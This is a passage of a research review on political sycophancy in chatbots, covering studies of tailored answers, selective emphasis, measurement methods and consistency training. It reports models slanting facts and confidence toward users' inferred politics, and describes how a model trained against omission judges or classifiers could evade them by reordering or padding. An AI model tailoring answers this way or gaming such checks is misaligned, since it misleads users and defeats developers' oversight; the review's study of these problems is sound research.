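In ordinary conversations, agreement and one-sided facts usually come together. The last of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separated the two, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Participants' enjoyment came mainly from the validation rather than the one-sided facts. If raters reward what they enjoy, they would mostly reward validation, and one-sided facts in a neutral tone might earn little. This counts against the idea that raters reward emphasis itself.

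Users judge how biased a chatbot is as well as how much they enjoy it. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A developer who tried to remove slant by asking raters to pick the less biased answer could therefore end up rewarding the answer that leans towards the rater's views, even when the rater was trying to be fair.

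People's ratings of advice about personal conflicts point the same way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found in three experiments with 2,405 participants that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though these distorted their judgement. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* adds that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, yet participants rated them higher in quality. PsyPost reports that people often described the flattering programs as fair and honest. Leaving out the other person's perspective didn't prevent high ratings, but it is unclear whether it contributed to them, because the same answers also told users that they were in the right.

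In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stronger content moderation with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. People rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable one. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26).

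Making the chatbot more agreeable than its default did not significantly raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain say this may be because the default was already quite sycophantic. They also can't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. An answer that politely slants its evidence towards the user's view avoids both problems, so it could plausibly score as well as open agreement, but the experiment didn't test one.

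There is some evidence that people are bad at noticing a one-sided selection. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about number sequences, which was that the numbers were even. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply evidence confirming the user's guess. People who instead received random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often.

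The studies support a modest preference for answers that agree with the rater, with large differences between groups of raters. They also suggest that raters rarely mark an answer down for what it leaves out. No study asked raters to choose between two accurate answers that made the same claims in different proportions, so we can only guess whether raters prefer slanted emphasis in itself.

Even a small preference could matter. Under the same assumptions as before, raters who chose the slanted answer 51% of the time would turn an even split into 60% slanted answers, while indifferent raters would leave it unchanged. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 such comparisons.

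## How is selective emphasis measured, and how much of it do models show?

Selective emphasis doesn't produce contradictory statements that researchers can count, so they need other ways to find it. They can ask judges whether an answer leaves out one side's facts or hedges only one side's claims. They can list the relevant facts and compare which ones each user receives. Or they can train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's answer alone.

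### What each measure can catch

The jobs-first and incomes-first answers on the minimum wage contain six facts between them. Three count against a $17 minimum: fewer jobs, losses concentrated among young and less educated people, and higher prices. Three count in its favour: higher pay, less poverty, and the Congressional Budget Office's lower estimate of how strongly employment responds. The jobs-first answer includes all three facts against and one in favour, while the incomes-first answer includes one against and all three in favour.

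The table is an invented example that applies the measures to five ways of answering a conservative and a liberal user. It assumes that the judge detects every omission and uneven caveat, and that the classifier has already been given many answers to each kind of user.

| What the two users receive | Answers the judge flags | Facts that reach only one user | Classifier's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
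| Jobs-first for the conservative, incomes-first for the liberal | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Jobs-first for both | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 50% |
| All six facts for both, in opposite orders | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| All six facts for both, with the uncertainty warning only on the figures each user dislikes | 2 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| All six facts for both, with the same order and warnings | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 50% |

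The judge reads one answer at a time, so to measure tailoring, researchers have to compare how often it flags answers written with and without information about the user. It also misses slant that comes from the order of the facts unless its instructions mention order.

An inventory of facts is easier to audit, because anyone can check whether an answer includes each one. Its weakness is that the list depends on the sources used to build it. A researcher who used the Economic Policy Institute's publications would list different facts from one who used the Employment Policies Institute's. A plain inventory also ignores the order of the facts and any caveats attached to them.

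The classifier responds to any difference that goes with the user's politics. Suppose that a chatbot gives the answer $a$ with probability $P(a)$ to conservative users and $Q(a)$ to liberal users, and that the two groups are equally common. The best possible classifier is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_a \left|P(a) - Q(a)\right|$$

If 80% of conservatives and 30% of liberals get the jobs-first answer, and everyone else gets the incomes-first one, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, only when both groups get the same mix of answers. A real classifier may do worse, so a score near 50% could mean that it missed the pattern. A high score could come from something harmless, such as the chatbot copying a casual writing style that is more common among one side's users.

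### Thirteen models and 450 policy questions

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used judges to measure omission. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, which gave the judges a definite list of facts to look for. The minimum wage item, for example, reports that low-wage workers' hourly earnings rose by 20% after a city raised its minimum, while 12% of small businesses said they had moved to areas with lower requirements.

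Thirteen models commented on each news item under four conditions. The prompt contained only the item, the item and a description of the user's political group, the item and a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion in the first person, or all three. The user's group was one of nine that the Pew Research Center identified in 2021. The models were told to give an opinion on the item in at most 200 words and not to mention the user's group.

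Three AI judges then scored the political lean of each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right) and marked four kinds of bias by majority vote. The judges saw the dilemma, the news item and the answer, but not what the user had said. The table shows two of these biases, averaged across the models.

| What the model knew about the user | Answer omits one side's facts | Answer treats one position as the only defensible one |
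|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political group | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Political group and opinion | 39% | 49% |

When the model had no information about the user, 9% of the answers omitted one side's facts. Tailoring is measured as the increase over that baseline, which was 11 percentage points when the model was given the user's political group, 19 when it was given an opinion and 30 when it was given both. The two separate effects therefore add up almost exactly to the combined one. In contrast, every model's average shift in stance with both cues was well short of the sum of the separate shifts. A researcher who tracked only stance would conclude that a second cue adds little, even though the answers were omitting one side's facts more often.

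Naming only a political group moved the stance of all 13 models towards that group's politics. The largest shifts were 9 points for right-leaning groups and 7 for left-leaning ones. Yet the judges found no omission in 80% of these answers, and Fu and colleagues conclude that tailoring to identity is harder to notice because the answers appear balanced. The answers do appear balanced on the two faults in the table, but the judges also marked many of the same answers for loaded contrasts or uneven hedging.

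The flag for loaded contrasts and uneven hedging was a poor measure of tailoring because the judges applied it to most untailored answers, which left little room for the rate to rise. On economic questions, they flagged about 80% of answers when the model knew nothing about the user, 69% with a political group and 66% with both cues. The instructions may explain the high starting rate, since an answer that gives an opinion will usually favour one side.

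There are reasons to treat the omission rates as rough too:

- Fu and colleagues compared the judges with people on 100 answers, and the correlation was 0.63. The judges' scores therefore account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers deliberately used the condition in which the judges agreed with each other least, so agreement may be better elsewhere.
- The human check covered only the stance scores. Fu and colleagues report no comparison between the judges' omission flags and human judgements.
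- Two of the three judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B, were also among the models under test.
- Some answers that omit facts may also reverse a claim. The 39% is the share of answers with omissions, and only part of it may be selective emphasis in the strict sense.

Fu and colleagues argue that a judge's bias should cancel out when they compare conditions. A constant bias does cancel out, such as scoring everything slightly too far left. But the bias doesn't cancel out if the judge notices a missing left-wing fact more readily than a missing right-wing one, because the cues change which facts go missing.

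When a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right by nearly 7 points. But the results for conflicting cues need particular care, because GPT-4.1 didn't always write opinions that conflicted with the user's group. In one published example, it had to write a right-leaning opinion on family leave in the voice of a young left-wing user, but the text ends by calling for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor".

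### Do the differences between models point to displacement?

Models swayed more by a user's identity tended to be swayed less by the user's stated opinions. Fu and colleagues measured how far each cue pulled a model to the right compared with the left. Identity moved Kimi K2.5 by 15.8 points, while stated opinions moved it 5.2 points away from the user's view. Identity moved Llama 3.3 70B by 4.6 points and opinions moved it by 10.3. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites.

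Fu and colleagues compare two cues, users' opinions and users' identity, and a model can respond to either by reversing a claim or by selecting its facts. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether selective emphasis has replaced claim reversal. Tailoring may instead have moved from opinions to identity, because developers know that models echo users' opinions and may have trained against it, while fewer tests cover identity. Kimi K2.5 looks like such a case.

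The omission rates are more informative. The table gives them for the energy questions and the four models that Fu and colleagues single out.

| Model | Nothing | Political group | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 50% | 21% | 56% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8% | 45% | 16% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 12% | 55% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3% | 7% | 38% | 27% |

Kimi K2.5's omission rate rose by only 3 points when users stated an opinion. A sharp rise would be expected if training against agreement with opinions had pushed the model towards selective emphasis. Llama 3.3 70B, which followed opinions most, also omitted the most in response to them. Fu and colleagues also found that, when users stated opinions, answers with omissions tended to have larger shifts in stance. Stance and omission seem to move together when the cue is the same, which fits spillover better than displacement.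 This evidence is indirect, because a shift in stance is not the same as a claim reversal.

A correlation across 13 models also cannot show what caused the pattern. The models come from 12 developers and differ in size and training data, among other things, and Fu and colleagues had no record of which ones had been trained against sycophancy. The ranking could also reflect where the cues appeared. The political group was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, while the opinion was in the user's message. Models that give more weight to system prompts would therefore look more susceptible to identity cues.

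Fu and colleagues tested this by swapping the positions for two models, with 30 questions each. Identity still affected Qwen3 32B and opinions still affected Llama 3.3 70B, so position can't be the whole explanation. But the test was too small to show whether the ranking of all 13 models would stay the same after the swap. The correlation of −0.76 is also imprecise because there are so few models. By a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9.

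### Different confidence in the same fact

A chatbot can also vary how firmly it states a fact. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Pandering* by having a DeepSeek model play five kinds of user, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment left-wing one. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. At the end of each session, the researchers asked the chatbot the same six factual questions.

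One question was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with an outright "no" about 60–70% of the time for the most conservative users, compared with more than 85% for centrist and liberal users. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the most conservative users. When the chatbots hedged, they typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. A contradiction check would pass an outright "no" paired with a hedged answer, because neither claims that many illegal immigrants voted.

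The pattern did not extend to every subject. ChatGPT attributed global warming to human activity whatever the user's politics, and it almost always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that tailoring depends on how much room a question leaves for hedging. When asked about election claims, a chatbot can acknowledge a worry without endorsing it, but an answer about vaccines without a clear "no" could look like medical misinformation.

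The researchers coded the open-ended answers by looking for certain kinds of language, and the categories overlap, so one answer can both mention "claims" and say there is "no evidence". A hedged answer isn't necessarily worse, since "no credible evidence of widespread fraud" may be more precise than a flat "no". The choice between them is tailoring because it follows the user's politics.

*AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended ideologically distinct news sources. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. A contradiction check could catch the differences in confidence if the chatbot had to state its confidence as a number, but someone would have to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

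Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people would. They also checked whether the simulated users had drifted towards the chatbot's views, since that could look like the chatbot agreeing with them. The confrontational users almost never moved towards its views, and they received the most pandering.

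### Loaded wording and declared politics

Other researchers count how often a model changes sides. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built POLI-SHIFT, a set of tests covering ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They ran it on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed ones. In one test, they asked each question in two vocabularies, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The table shows how often the models supported opposite sides of the issue.

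| Models | Multiple choice | Open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

These reversals come from the wording of the question, and the prompts gave no information about the user. They are only partial evidence of audience tailoring, because a loaded term can carry its own assumption and slightly change the question. Some may also be noise. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated identical multiple-choice prompts, Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself in 10.9% of the vocabulary cases, though no other model exceeded 8.7%.

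The open-text results are closer to what users see. Models changed sides less often when they wrote out an answer, but their answers still leaned towards the question's vocabulary. On a five-point scale, answers to the two versions of a question differed by 0.27 to 0.92 points for the open-weight models and 0.25 to 0.36 for the closed ones. The differences were larger when the question contained a political premise. For example, a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in the other. With such premises, the answers differed by 1.02 to 2.21 points for the open-weight models and 0.70 to 1.79 for the closed ones.

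Selective emphasis could produce this combination of few reversals and a steady lean, but so could simpler changes, such as a weaker endorsement of the same policy. A stance score can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the effect of premises may also be legitimate, since an answer to a question about public services should include facts about public services.

The scores were fairly reliable. On 200 answers from open-weight models, the median score from the three AI judges correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings, compared with 0.63 in Fu and colleagues' check. The judges agreed with each other less on the closed models' answers, and the open-weight models' reversal rate in open text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

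In another test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same questions but varied the description of the user. Stating the user's ideology had a large effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. All the answers were multiple choice, so the test could measure changes in the strength of an answer but not in which facts a model chose to mention.

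A Brazilian study found the same tendency in more models. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article for the news agency of the study's funder, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas compared 21 models' answers to a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user with no stated politics. All 21 models moved towards the user's side. Llama 3.1 8B moved the least, while Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano moved the most. Gemma 3 27B also had one of the largest gaps in POLI-SHIFT, at 1.47 points.

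The Brazilian models tailored more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. That resembles Bisbee and colleagues' finding that chatbots have more room to tailor their answers on some subjects than on others. La Banca writes that the answers were not factually wrong but omitted facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view. This matches the definition of selective emphasis, but the article reports only the shifts in stance and doesn't count the omitted facts.

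### Real users and long arguments

Simulated users state their politics more clearly than real users do. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students at US colleges. They asked two models to explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without the student's conversation history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their views.

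The task suits selective emphasis well, because a model can describe different immigration policies to different students without contradicting itself. Chat history alone made no significant difference to the ratings, but they rose with how accurately the model could infer the student's politics from it. The researchers measured this by asking the model to describe the student's views and asking the student how accurate the description was. Each step up the five-step accuracy scale went with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate inference therefore went with ratings about 0.4 and 0.24 points higher, respectively, than no inference. This is a modest effect, and it came from ordinary chat, mostly on topics unrelated to politics.

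The students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs. That figure includes differences in either direction, and two explanations written without any history would also differ by chance, so it doesn't show that half of the answers were tailored. Jain and colleagues didn't ask students to rate such a pair, so the share due to chance is unknown.

The political test also left out memory profiles, the summaries of a user that many chatbots keep between conversations. In a separate test on personal advice, a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percentage points more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong, compared with 12 points for the conversation history. If memory has a similar effect on political explanations, the political results underestimate how much tailoring users of those chatbots get.

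Users' arguments may matter more than what a chatbot knows about them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to pension reform. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided, each for five turns. In one set of conversations, the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other, the user argued a side and never asked. A judge read the assistant's last reply. A topic counted as sycophantic if the assistant sided with both the user who agreed and the user who disagreed.

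| Assistant | Sycophantic topics, direct questions | Sycophantic topics, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |

Nogueira and colleagues describe the rate under debate as two to three times higher than for direct questions, but the ratio of the medians is about 1.6. The two columns also measure slightly different things. For direct questions, the judge looked for an opinion. In debates, where assistants seldom state one, it looked at whether the assistant conceded the user's arguments, pushed back or stayed balanced. Conceding a good argument is sometimes right, and a reply that praises one side's case without endorsing it falls between claim reversal and selective emphasis. Chance also affects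 the rates, since an assistant that picked a side at random in every conversation would count as sycophantic on a quarter of topics.

Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the assistants. This doesn't seem to have biased the results in the company's favour, since the larger of its two assistants, Sabiá-4, was sycophantic on 92.1% of topics in debate.

For a contradiction penalty, the gap between the columns matters more than the exact rates. A developer who tested for reversals only with direct questions would find few in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the penalty would rarely apply, and much of the tailoring a user would encounter in an argument would remain.

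### Do models with fewer reversals show less selective emphasis?

If penalising contradictory answers commonly led models to tailor by emphasis instead, the models that reverse their answers least should slant their emphasis most. The published results don't consistently show this pattern, but they also don't show that a low reversal rate guarantees balanced answers.

In POLI-SHIFT, the closed models reversed less than the open-weight ones and also tended to shift less, but the shifts didn't shrink in proportion. On multiple-choice questions with loaded wording, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in at most 0.9%. Yet the gap between each model's answers to liberal and conservative users was almost the same, at 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused 17.9% of the prompts that described a user.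 However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the effect of ideology remained when they compared only questions answered for every kind of user.

A reversal rate can fall this far without much change in the lean, because only shifts that cross the midpoint of the scale count as reversals. Suppose one model moves from 4.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale when the user's politics change, and another moves from 3.3 to 2.7. Both shifted by 0.6 points, but only the second crossed 3 and changed sides. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that a model has firm views, and it may still lean as much within those views as any other model.

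Fu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they measure stance and omission in the same answers. When a model resisted a cue, it also omitted less in response to it. But resistance to one cue did not predict resistance to the other, and models that resisted stated opinions were often the worst at resisting identity cues. A developer who penalised reversals after stated opinions could therefore see improvement on that cue, in both stance and omission, without any change in how the model treats a user whose politics it has inferred.

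The Kimi models come closest to the pattern that displacement predicts. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the few assistants to hold its position when users argued with it in Nogueira and colleagues' tests, while Kimi K2.5 omitted one side's facts in half of its energy answers when it knew the user's political group. However, these are different versions, tested in different languages on different tasks. Kimi K2.5 also moved by as much as 9 points on a 20-point scale, which is far too much to be a subtle replacement for reversing its claims.

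A model can also score low on sycophancy by disagreeing with users. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy rate in the Portuguese tests, but on about a fifth of the debate topics it opposed whichever side the user took. Those answers contradict each other, as sycophantic ones do, so a contradiction penalty would lower their reward too.

None of these studies counted contradictions and omissions separately in the same pair of answers. Doing so could show how often answers omit something without contradicting each other, which is the selective emphasis that a contradiction penalty would miss.

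### What happens when a measure becomes a training target?

All of these measures work as diagnostics partly because nobody has trained the models to do well on them. If a developer lowered the reward for every answer that an omission judge flagged, the model could most easily avoid the penalty by mentioning the other side once, as the jobs-first answer already does. A stricter judge might require two facts from each side, but the model could still favour one side by giving most of the space to the two facts the user would welcome and putting the other two in a subordinate clause.

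A fact inventory is more precise but has the same weakness. A chatbot could include all six minimum-wage facts for every user and still give 90 words to job losses and 30 to everything else. If the developer counted the words for each fact, the chatbot could still slant its answer through the order of the facts or the choice of verbs, since "the agency warned" and "the agency estimated" are the same length. It could also add facts the inventory doesn't count, such as a story about a restaurant that closed.

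The classifier is a harder test to pass because it responds to every difference it can detect, including order and tone. But training against a fixed classifier removes only the differences that classifier uses. Its accuracy could fall to 50% while a new classifier, trained on the chatbot's latest answers, was still 75% accurate, so the developer would have to keep retraining the classifier. A classifier that sorts users into left and right would also miss tailoring along other lines, such as different answers for a union member and a shop owner.

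A model trained to state the same confidence to every user, on a scale from 0 to 100, could still open its answer with "there have been serious concerns" for some users and "no" for others. The judge in the Portuguese tests could also miss tailoring, because by default it read only the last of five replies. An assistant could concede every point for four turns and finish with a balanced paragraph.

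Users' own ratings, which Jain and colleagues relied on, would be a particularly poor target, because people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

Combining several measures would make each of these shortcuts harder, because an answer that devotes most of its words to one side might pass the inventory but fail the classifier. Developers could also keep one measure out of training and use it only for testing. That measure stays reliable only if they don't also use it to choose between versions of the model. Keeping the best-scoring of 50 trained versions selects for whatever scores well on the measure, just as keeping the best-scoring of many drafts did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

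## What has consistency training done to tailoring in experiments?

Consistency training made models less sycophantic in one set of experiments and more sycophantic in another. The training copies how a model already behaves when users state no opinion, and differences in that behaviour seem to be the main reason the results differed. Neither set of experiments measured emphasis.

### Picking the user's wrong answer less often

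Irpan and colleagues took training questions from three existing tests and paired each question with a copy in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They trained four open Gemma models and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

The experiments compared four training methods. Bias-augmented training copies the text of the model's clean answer, the one it gives when the user states no preference. Activation training copies the model's internal activity in that case. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes the model towards its clean answer and away from the answer it gave when the user stated a preference. Stale-data training uses target answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

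The left figure in each table cell is how often the model picked the user's wrong option, and the right figure is its accuracy on the same test without a suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | Activation | Bias-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51% / 61% | 38% / 53% | 28% / 61% | 36% / 59% | 38% / 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% / 77% | 30% / 77% | 28% / 77% | 18% / 78% | 20% / 79% |
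| Gemma 3 4B | 38% / 66% | 36% / 65% | 34% / 65% | 27% / 67% | 26% / 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32% / 81% | 27% / 80% | 28% / 83% | 20% / 83% | 21% / 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% / 90% | 19% / 66% | 27% / 90% | 13% / 88% | 11% / 89% |

Bias-augmented training reduced sycophancy in all five models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Activation training reduced the Gemma models' sycophancy about as much but had no clear effect on Gemini's. It also lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both the smallest Gemma model and Gemini.

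DPO is the closest of these methods to a contradiction penalty, because it trains the model away from the answer it gave to the opinionated user. It worked best of all on the smallest model but nearly doubled Gemini's sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps Gemini seldom gave in to the user before the training, so many of the answers it learned to avoid were correct.

Even the methods that worked left much of the user's influence in place. A model that ignored the user would still sometimes pick the wrong option the user suggested, by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the questions wrong, so with three wrong options per question it would pick the user's about 13% of the time. After subtracting this baseline, bias-augmented training removed roughly 30–45% of the user's influence, depending on the model. Activation training removed 40–55% in the Gemma models and about 6%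 in Gemini. These are this report's own estimates, and they assume that a model's mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

The test can't measure emphasis because the answer is a letter. A model could stop choosing the user's option and still give most of a longer reply to the evidence the user likes.

A side experiment by Irpan and colleagues suggests that this could happen. Activation training made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, but it made no meaningful difference to how likely the model was to write out its clean answers. Bias-augmented training does move the full text towards the clean text, so it is the better candidate for reducing selective emphasis, but nobody has scored long political answers from models trained this way.

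Irpan and colleagues warn that training a model to ignore one kind of cue can make it ignore too much. When they used the same method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, the share of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks that Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73%. Chatbots trained to disregard users' politics might become similarly cautious on political questions.

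### Training that made agreement worse

Africa and Mani tested seven consistency methods. Two were bias-augmented and activation training, and the other five have the model produce its own training examples, such as by revising a draft or writing several answers and keeping the one it gave the highest probability. They first fine-tuned seven open models to show one of four faults, then applied the methods and measured whether the fault shrank.

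To induce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on exchanges in which a user always proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. At test time, the users were wrong. One, for example, thought the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, when it is 6. A model counted as sycophantic if it confirmed the mistake.

The table gives the average change in how often models showed each fault, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues also used.

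| Fault | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test instead of doing the task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour, learned from narrow bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, whereas a method with no effect would reduce it in about half. There is good evidence that activation training increased sycophancy, which fell in only 2 of its 20 runs. The evidence that bias-augmented training increased it is weaker, because sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

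Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682. The total seems to include only 80 of the 160 runs with activation and bias-augmented training. The discrepancy doesn't affect the percentages for sycophancy.

The effect depended heavily on the starting model. In Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained before sycophancy was added, consistency training raised it by 19.8 points on average. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. People mostly use instruction-tuned chatbots, so the second figure is closer to their situation. But Africa and Mani point out that developers increasingly fine-tune base models themselves and may apply consistency training before any preference training.

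Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their result and that of Irpan and colleagues to the answers the models were trained to copy. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts, so copying their answers entrenched the sycophancy.

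This explains why the training didn't help, but it explains less well why sycophancy rose. Training a model to copy its clean answers should make its other answers more like them, so sycophancy should rise only if the clean answers were more sycophantic than the rest. In Africa and Mani's published example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so there is no user's answer to agree with. A model that has learned to confirm everything might still open with praise or a confirmation, and Africa and Mani describe the sycophantic outputs as a rigid template of validation and praise.

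A control experiment suggests a more specific reason why some of the other methods increased sycophancy. Their selection step seems to favour agreeable answers, much as rater preferences can. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points) when models trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection. It rose by 4.2 points when they kept their most probable answer and by 7.8 when they revised their drafts. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also raised it.

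If the reconciliation is right, whole-answer matching should reduce how much emphasis changes with the user's politics but preserve any slant that the model gives everyone. The arithmetic task can't test either prediction, because a greatest common divisor has one right value and a model can't favour a user by choosing which evidence about it to mention.

The training also changed behaviour unrelated to the four faults. The average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who adds a contradiction penalty and then checks only for contradictions could miss such changes.

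### Reducing agreement with everyone

A method can also reduce sycophancy by making a model less agreeable in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested for this by having a user make opposite statements to Llama 3 8B in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven of the 25 topics, the model usually agreed with both statements, which is the simplest form of claim reversal.

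The experiment then changed the model's activations with a steering direction computed from the difference between its agreeing and disagreeing answers. Agreement on the seven topics started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct statements of fact, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by only 14%. The steering would have looked successful on a count of contradictions, and also on a standard sycophancy test, because that test covers only users who are wrong, and the model already rejected nearly all of the false factual statements.

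The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction affected both. The side effect was larger under a neutral prompt than under the experiment's main prompt, which told the model to behave like a friend in casual conversation. The main prompt also produced most of the sycophancy. Without it, agreement on the same topics was 5% before any steering.

This is limited evidence about training, because the experiment steered one small model while it was running instead of training it. Steering had much less effect on a second model, from Mistral, and the experiment scored only whether the model said yes or no. Still, it shows why a test of a contradiction penalty should include users whose opinions are well supported. Otherwise, a chatbot that has learned to resist every user's opinion would look like one that has stopped tailoring.

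### Hiding which opinion is the user's

A developer can hide from a model which opinion is the user's, instead of training it to ignore that opinion. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this on 60 disputes over matters such as shared flats, loans and inheritance. The prompt contained both people's accounts, one headed as the user's side, and asked the model to side with "You" or "Them". Swapping the headings changed only which account was presented as the user's.

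The swap shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of favouring a given account by 9.3 on average, enough to take a model from about 1% support to 99%. For the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, the shift was 16.1. Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's helped only a little, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the two accounts labelled "Person D" and "Person Q". The copy knew both opinions but not which one the user held. Qwen adopted its copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, and both became much less sycophantic than under any instruction. Some sycophancy remained, as GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that some of the sycophancy is deliberate, but the visible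 heading could also have kept influencing the answer unintentionally.

The remaining gap matters more for long answers, because the model that sees the user's side still writes the final answer. It could keep the copy's verdict but reorder the evidence around it, which would not show in a one-word answer. If the developer sent the user the copy's text unchanged, the emphasis could not depend on anything the copy wasn't given.

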